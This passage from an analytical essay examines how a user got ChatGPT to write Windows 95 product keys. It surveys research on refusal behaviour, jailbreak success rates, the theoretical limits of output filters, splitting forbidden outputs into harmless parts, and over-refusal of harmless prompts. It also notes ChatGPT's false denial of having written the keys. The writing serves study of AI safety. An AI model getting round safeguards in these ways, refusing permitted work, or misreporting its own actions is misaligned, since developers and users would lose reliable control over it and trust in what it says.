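However, the denial may have been a stock reply to any message about free keys. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how models word their refusals, found that older models often used a template. GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its refusals, while most of the newer models usually gave ethical reasons. The study only partly supports this explanation, because ChatGPT did give Enderman reasons in March 2023. Either way, the denial is evidence about what triggered a refusal, but it doesn't show whether ChatGPT had recognised the strings as keys when it wrote them.

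ChatGPT probably did not refuse simply because the request contained the words "Windows" and "key". In the Slashdot comments on the Tom's Hardware story, one reader reported that ChatGPT had readily listed the generic keys for Windows 10, a request that named both the product and the keys, though this is only one anecdote.

A larger study, *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026), offers similar evidence. It examined 2,390 requests from students defending computer networks in an authorised competition. The three models tested, including GPT-4o, refused 12.2% of them. They refused 30.5% of requests containing terms such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% of the others. Yet predictions of refusal based only on sensitive terms and claims of permission were little better than chance, scoring 0.57 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Predictions based on a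 numerical representation of the whole request scored 0.83.

So the models seem to have responded to how much a request resembled harmful ones overall, and single words contributed to that resemblance. They refused 21.8% of requests that said the work was authorised, but 13.7% of the same requests after the researchers removed that statement. Explaining that Windows 95 was abandonware might not have helped Enderman.

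When Enderman reworded the request, he both left out the name Windows 95 and supplied the rules for the key format. Sending the same format request with an added statement that the strings are Windows 95 keys would test TechRadar's claim. If ChatGPT refused, the name would have been decisive, and if it complied, supplying the rules would have been enough. None of the press reports mentions anyone trying this.

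The test would need several repeats, since models don't always respond to a request the same way. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, took prompts outside the harmful category that six models had refused and sent each one four more times. Depending on the model, between 2% and 15% of the prompts got both answers and refusals, although these shares depend heavily on how one counts borderline replies.

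### Did Enderman get around anything?

Several Slashdot readers thought there had been no trick. One wrote that ChatGPT had more or less done what it was told. Another compared the request to asking for a multiple of 99 with a certain number of digits, which he said would be a valid banknote number in some countries. Enderman supplied the whole rule, and ChatGPT contributed only close to random digits.

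The banknote comparison isn't quite fair, though, because a serial number is worthless without the banknote, while the string was all that Windows 95 required. Anyone who knew Windows 95 keys would also have recognised the format from the letters OEM and the range of dates, and ChatGPT had probably seen the published rules in training. It might have identified the format if Enderman had asked what it was for, but OpenAI's training in 2023 did little to make it check without being asked.

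It is also unclear whether this was a jailbreak, because OpenAI may not have restricted product keys at all. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) counts any on-topic answer to a restricted request as a success, even an inaccurate one, so a rate of one working key in 30 would not rule this case out. The researchers avoided the question of what was restricted in their own experiments by starting from requests that the developers had already classed as unsafe.

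Enderman got the Windows 95 keys that ChatGPT had refused to give him, but he supplied the only part that required any knowledge, so ChatGPT helped very little.

Enderman's trial with GPT-4 suggests that stronger refusal training would not have changed the outcome. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 responded to disallowed requests 82% less often than GPT-3.5, and a spokesperson made a similar point to Metz (2023) in *Sidestepping ChatGPT's guardrails 'like a video game' for jailbreak enthusiasts*. Yet GPT-4 complied with the format request and produced more working keys. This would be expected if the request did not look disallowed, either because the product's name was missing or because there was nothing to disallow.

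### Is there anything in the string to recognise?

A string is a product key only because some program accepts it. The same date, letters and digits could be a batch number on food packaging, and they would have unlocked nothing before Microsoft wrote the Windows 95 key check. On this view, ChatGPT could not have identified the string as a key from its characters alone.

A valid key has no label marking it as one, but anyone who has the rule for valid keys can check a string against it. A filter that contained the Windows 95 rules could pick out every valid key in ChatGPT's list. The same is true of signed keys.

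Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, make a more general argument about whether a filter can judge a model's output by its meaning. Their theorem considers all strings up to some maximum length and the set P of those that the filter permits. It depends on three conditions:

- The model can apply any reversible rewriting that a user describes, such as a cipher, to its output.
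- If a string is forbidden, a rewritten version is forbidden too when the recipient can reverse the rewriting, because the recipient can recover the content.
- The filter does not know which rewritings the user can reverse.

Under these conditions, P must either be empty or contain every string, so the filter must permit nothing or everything. Suppose that the filter permits a string A and forbids a string B. Some reversible rewriting turns B into A, such as one that swaps the two and leaves all other strings unchanged. When the model outputs A, the user may be able to recover B from it. By the second condition, the filter must then forbid A, which contradicts the assumption that it permits A.

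The theorem fits Enderman's case loosely at best. He did not ask ChatGPT to disguise a key, and the strings worked as ChatGPT wrote them. Glukhov and colleagues also accept that the first condition may not hold, because language models often make arithmetic mistakes. ChatGPT could not even follow the digit-sum rule. The theorem covers only filters that check the output alone, whereas Enderman's prompt stated the rules in plain English. The idea behind the second condition, that the danger of a string depends on what its recipient can do with it, does apply.

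Their other argument is closer to Enderman's case. Users who know how the parts of a forbidden output fit together can ask for each part separately and assemble them afterwards. The researchers give the example of ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Each of its functions can look harmless on its own. Enderman also knew the structure and needed only the contents, but he put the whole structure into a single request, where a filter could have detected it.

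Glukhov and colleagues point out that this method can be useless in practice. A model that supplies single letters doesn't help a user who must already know the text to arrange them. Enderman's request was close to that extreme.

We can't tell from either argument how often refusals fail. Even if every filter can be defeated in theory, a particular filter may still stop almost everything people send.

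### What controlled tests found

*Jailbroken* gives some idea of how often refusals failed in 2023. The researchers sent 32 harmful requests, based on OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety tests, to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3 using 30 methods, one of which left the request unchanged. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 3% of the unchanged requests, and Claude answered none. The most effective method for GPT-4 combined several techniques and got it to answer 94% of the requests, and 93% of a separate set of 317. Every model answered each of the 32 requests under at least one method.

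The researchers suggest two reasons for such failures. One is that a model's training to follow instructions can conflict with its training to refuse. The other is that a model learns to handle far more kinds of text than its safety training covers, so it may follow a request in an unfamiliar form without refusing. The second fits Enderman's request better, because his final prompt didn't pressure ChatGPT to break a rule. But his prompt contained only a format, unlike the researchers' requests, which still included the harmful question in some form.

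The experiment also shows how to find out which part of a prompt matters. Telling GPT-4 to begin its reply with an enthusiastic phrase succeeded 22% of the time, compared with 6% when the researchers replaced the phrase with a simple greeting. Adding the name "Windows 95" to Enderman's format request would similarly test whether the name matters.

Later models were less erratic, but wording still mattered. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 370 harmful requests in five forms each, including a paraphrase, a Chinese translation and an indirect question. Depending on the model, between 5% and 13% of the requests got a safe reply in the standard wording but an unsafe one in another form. No form was the most dangerous for every model, and when a single rewording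 had a clear effect, it usually made the model safer.

The researchers ran the same test on 250 harmless requests. The models answered these requests when they were in the standard wording but refused 6% to 18% of them in at least one other form. The researchers also repeated the standard wording of the harmful requests five times on two models, and a safe result never became unsafe. Chance variation therefore can't explain the changes on the harmful requests, at least for those two models.

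Zhou and colleagues wanted rewordings that kept the harmful purpose, and used another model to check whether they did. The indirect questions kept it only 82% of the time. Enderman's rewording might well have failed the same check, since someone reading it without background would see no purpose in it. That makes it an awkward example of inconsistent refusal, which normally means that a model responds in two ways to the same recognisable request.

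Jordan's tests of newer models suggest that refusal now depends more on what the user would receive. He took 265 requests for usable material, such as instructions or code, that models had sometimes refused and sometimes answered, and rewrote them as requests for an explanation of the same topic. The models consistently answered 263 of the rewritten requests. He would have expected about 29 if the rewriting had made no difference. Such a model might explain how the Windows 95 check works but refuse to write a key, provided it recognised the string as a key.

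Refusals of ordinary requests are fairly rare. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives rates of 2.3% to 4.3% for three open-weight models on 100,000 prompts from real conversations, some of which may have been harmful. On a test set of harmless prompts designed to look dangerous, Jordan found rates between 15% and 45%. The wording of refusals in the training data may contribute to these unnecessary refusals. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) found that models answered harmless but suspicious-looking requests more often when the training examples gave only the reason for refusing, without a standard refusal sentence. Using 15 different refusal sentences also helped, but less.

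### What developers have changed since 2023

With GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI moved from judging the request to judging the answer. It calls the new method safe-completions. During training, each reply gets a score between 0 and 1 for safety and another for helpfulness, and the reward is

reward = helpfulness × safety

A clearly unsafe reply earns no reward, however helpful it is. If a full answer would be unsafe, the model can still earn a reward by giving general information or suggesting an alternative. OpenAI also changed its test for illegal activities to whether a reply would materially lower the barrier to harm.

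To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training. Human reviewers rated 90% of replies from the safe-completions version as safe, compared with 87% from the version with refusal training. They found the safe-completions reply more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other reply in 30%.

Safe-completions would probably not stop the Windows 95 format request, and there is little reason it should, because the rules are public and a list of such strings hardly lowers any barrier to misuse. The safety score would be close to 1, so the reward would depend on whether the digits added up correctly. The method is more relevant to the grandmother and 0DIN cases, where a real key would be the same whatever story or game surrounded it.

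OpenAI also changed its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. According to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, one section of an earlier version was meant to cover every reason for refusing. The October 2026 version, introduced in OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, puts more weight on judgement in situations that instructions don't cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that models should respect firm safety boundaries, consider the foreseeable consequences of their actions, and use the rest of a conversation to understand what a user wants. The change may be smaller than it sounds, since Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and in practice.

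A model that followed the new version might connect the format request with an earlier request for a key in the same conversation. That would still not be a strong reason to refuse, because the foreseeable harm is small. The model could write the strings and mention that they look like Windows 95 keys. Under the Model Spec, models should also be truthful about what they have done, and by that standard ChatGPT's false denial was a worse mistake than writing the list.

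Some developers also use separate programs, called classifiers, to check requests before the model answers or to check its answers afterwards. Jordan found that classifiers account for a large share of some models' refusals. Of 7,664 test prompts, a classifier blocked 794 before Anthropic's Opus 5 had finished replying, and the model itself refused another 790. The test sets' makers had labelled 517 of the 794 blocked prompts harmless.

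A developer could easily stop Enderman's request with an input classifier that looks for the key format and an output filter that uses the digit-sum check to remove working keys. But the filter would also remove harmless strings that happened to pass the check, and with so little at stake, even a few wrongly blocked requests would probably do more harm than the keys.
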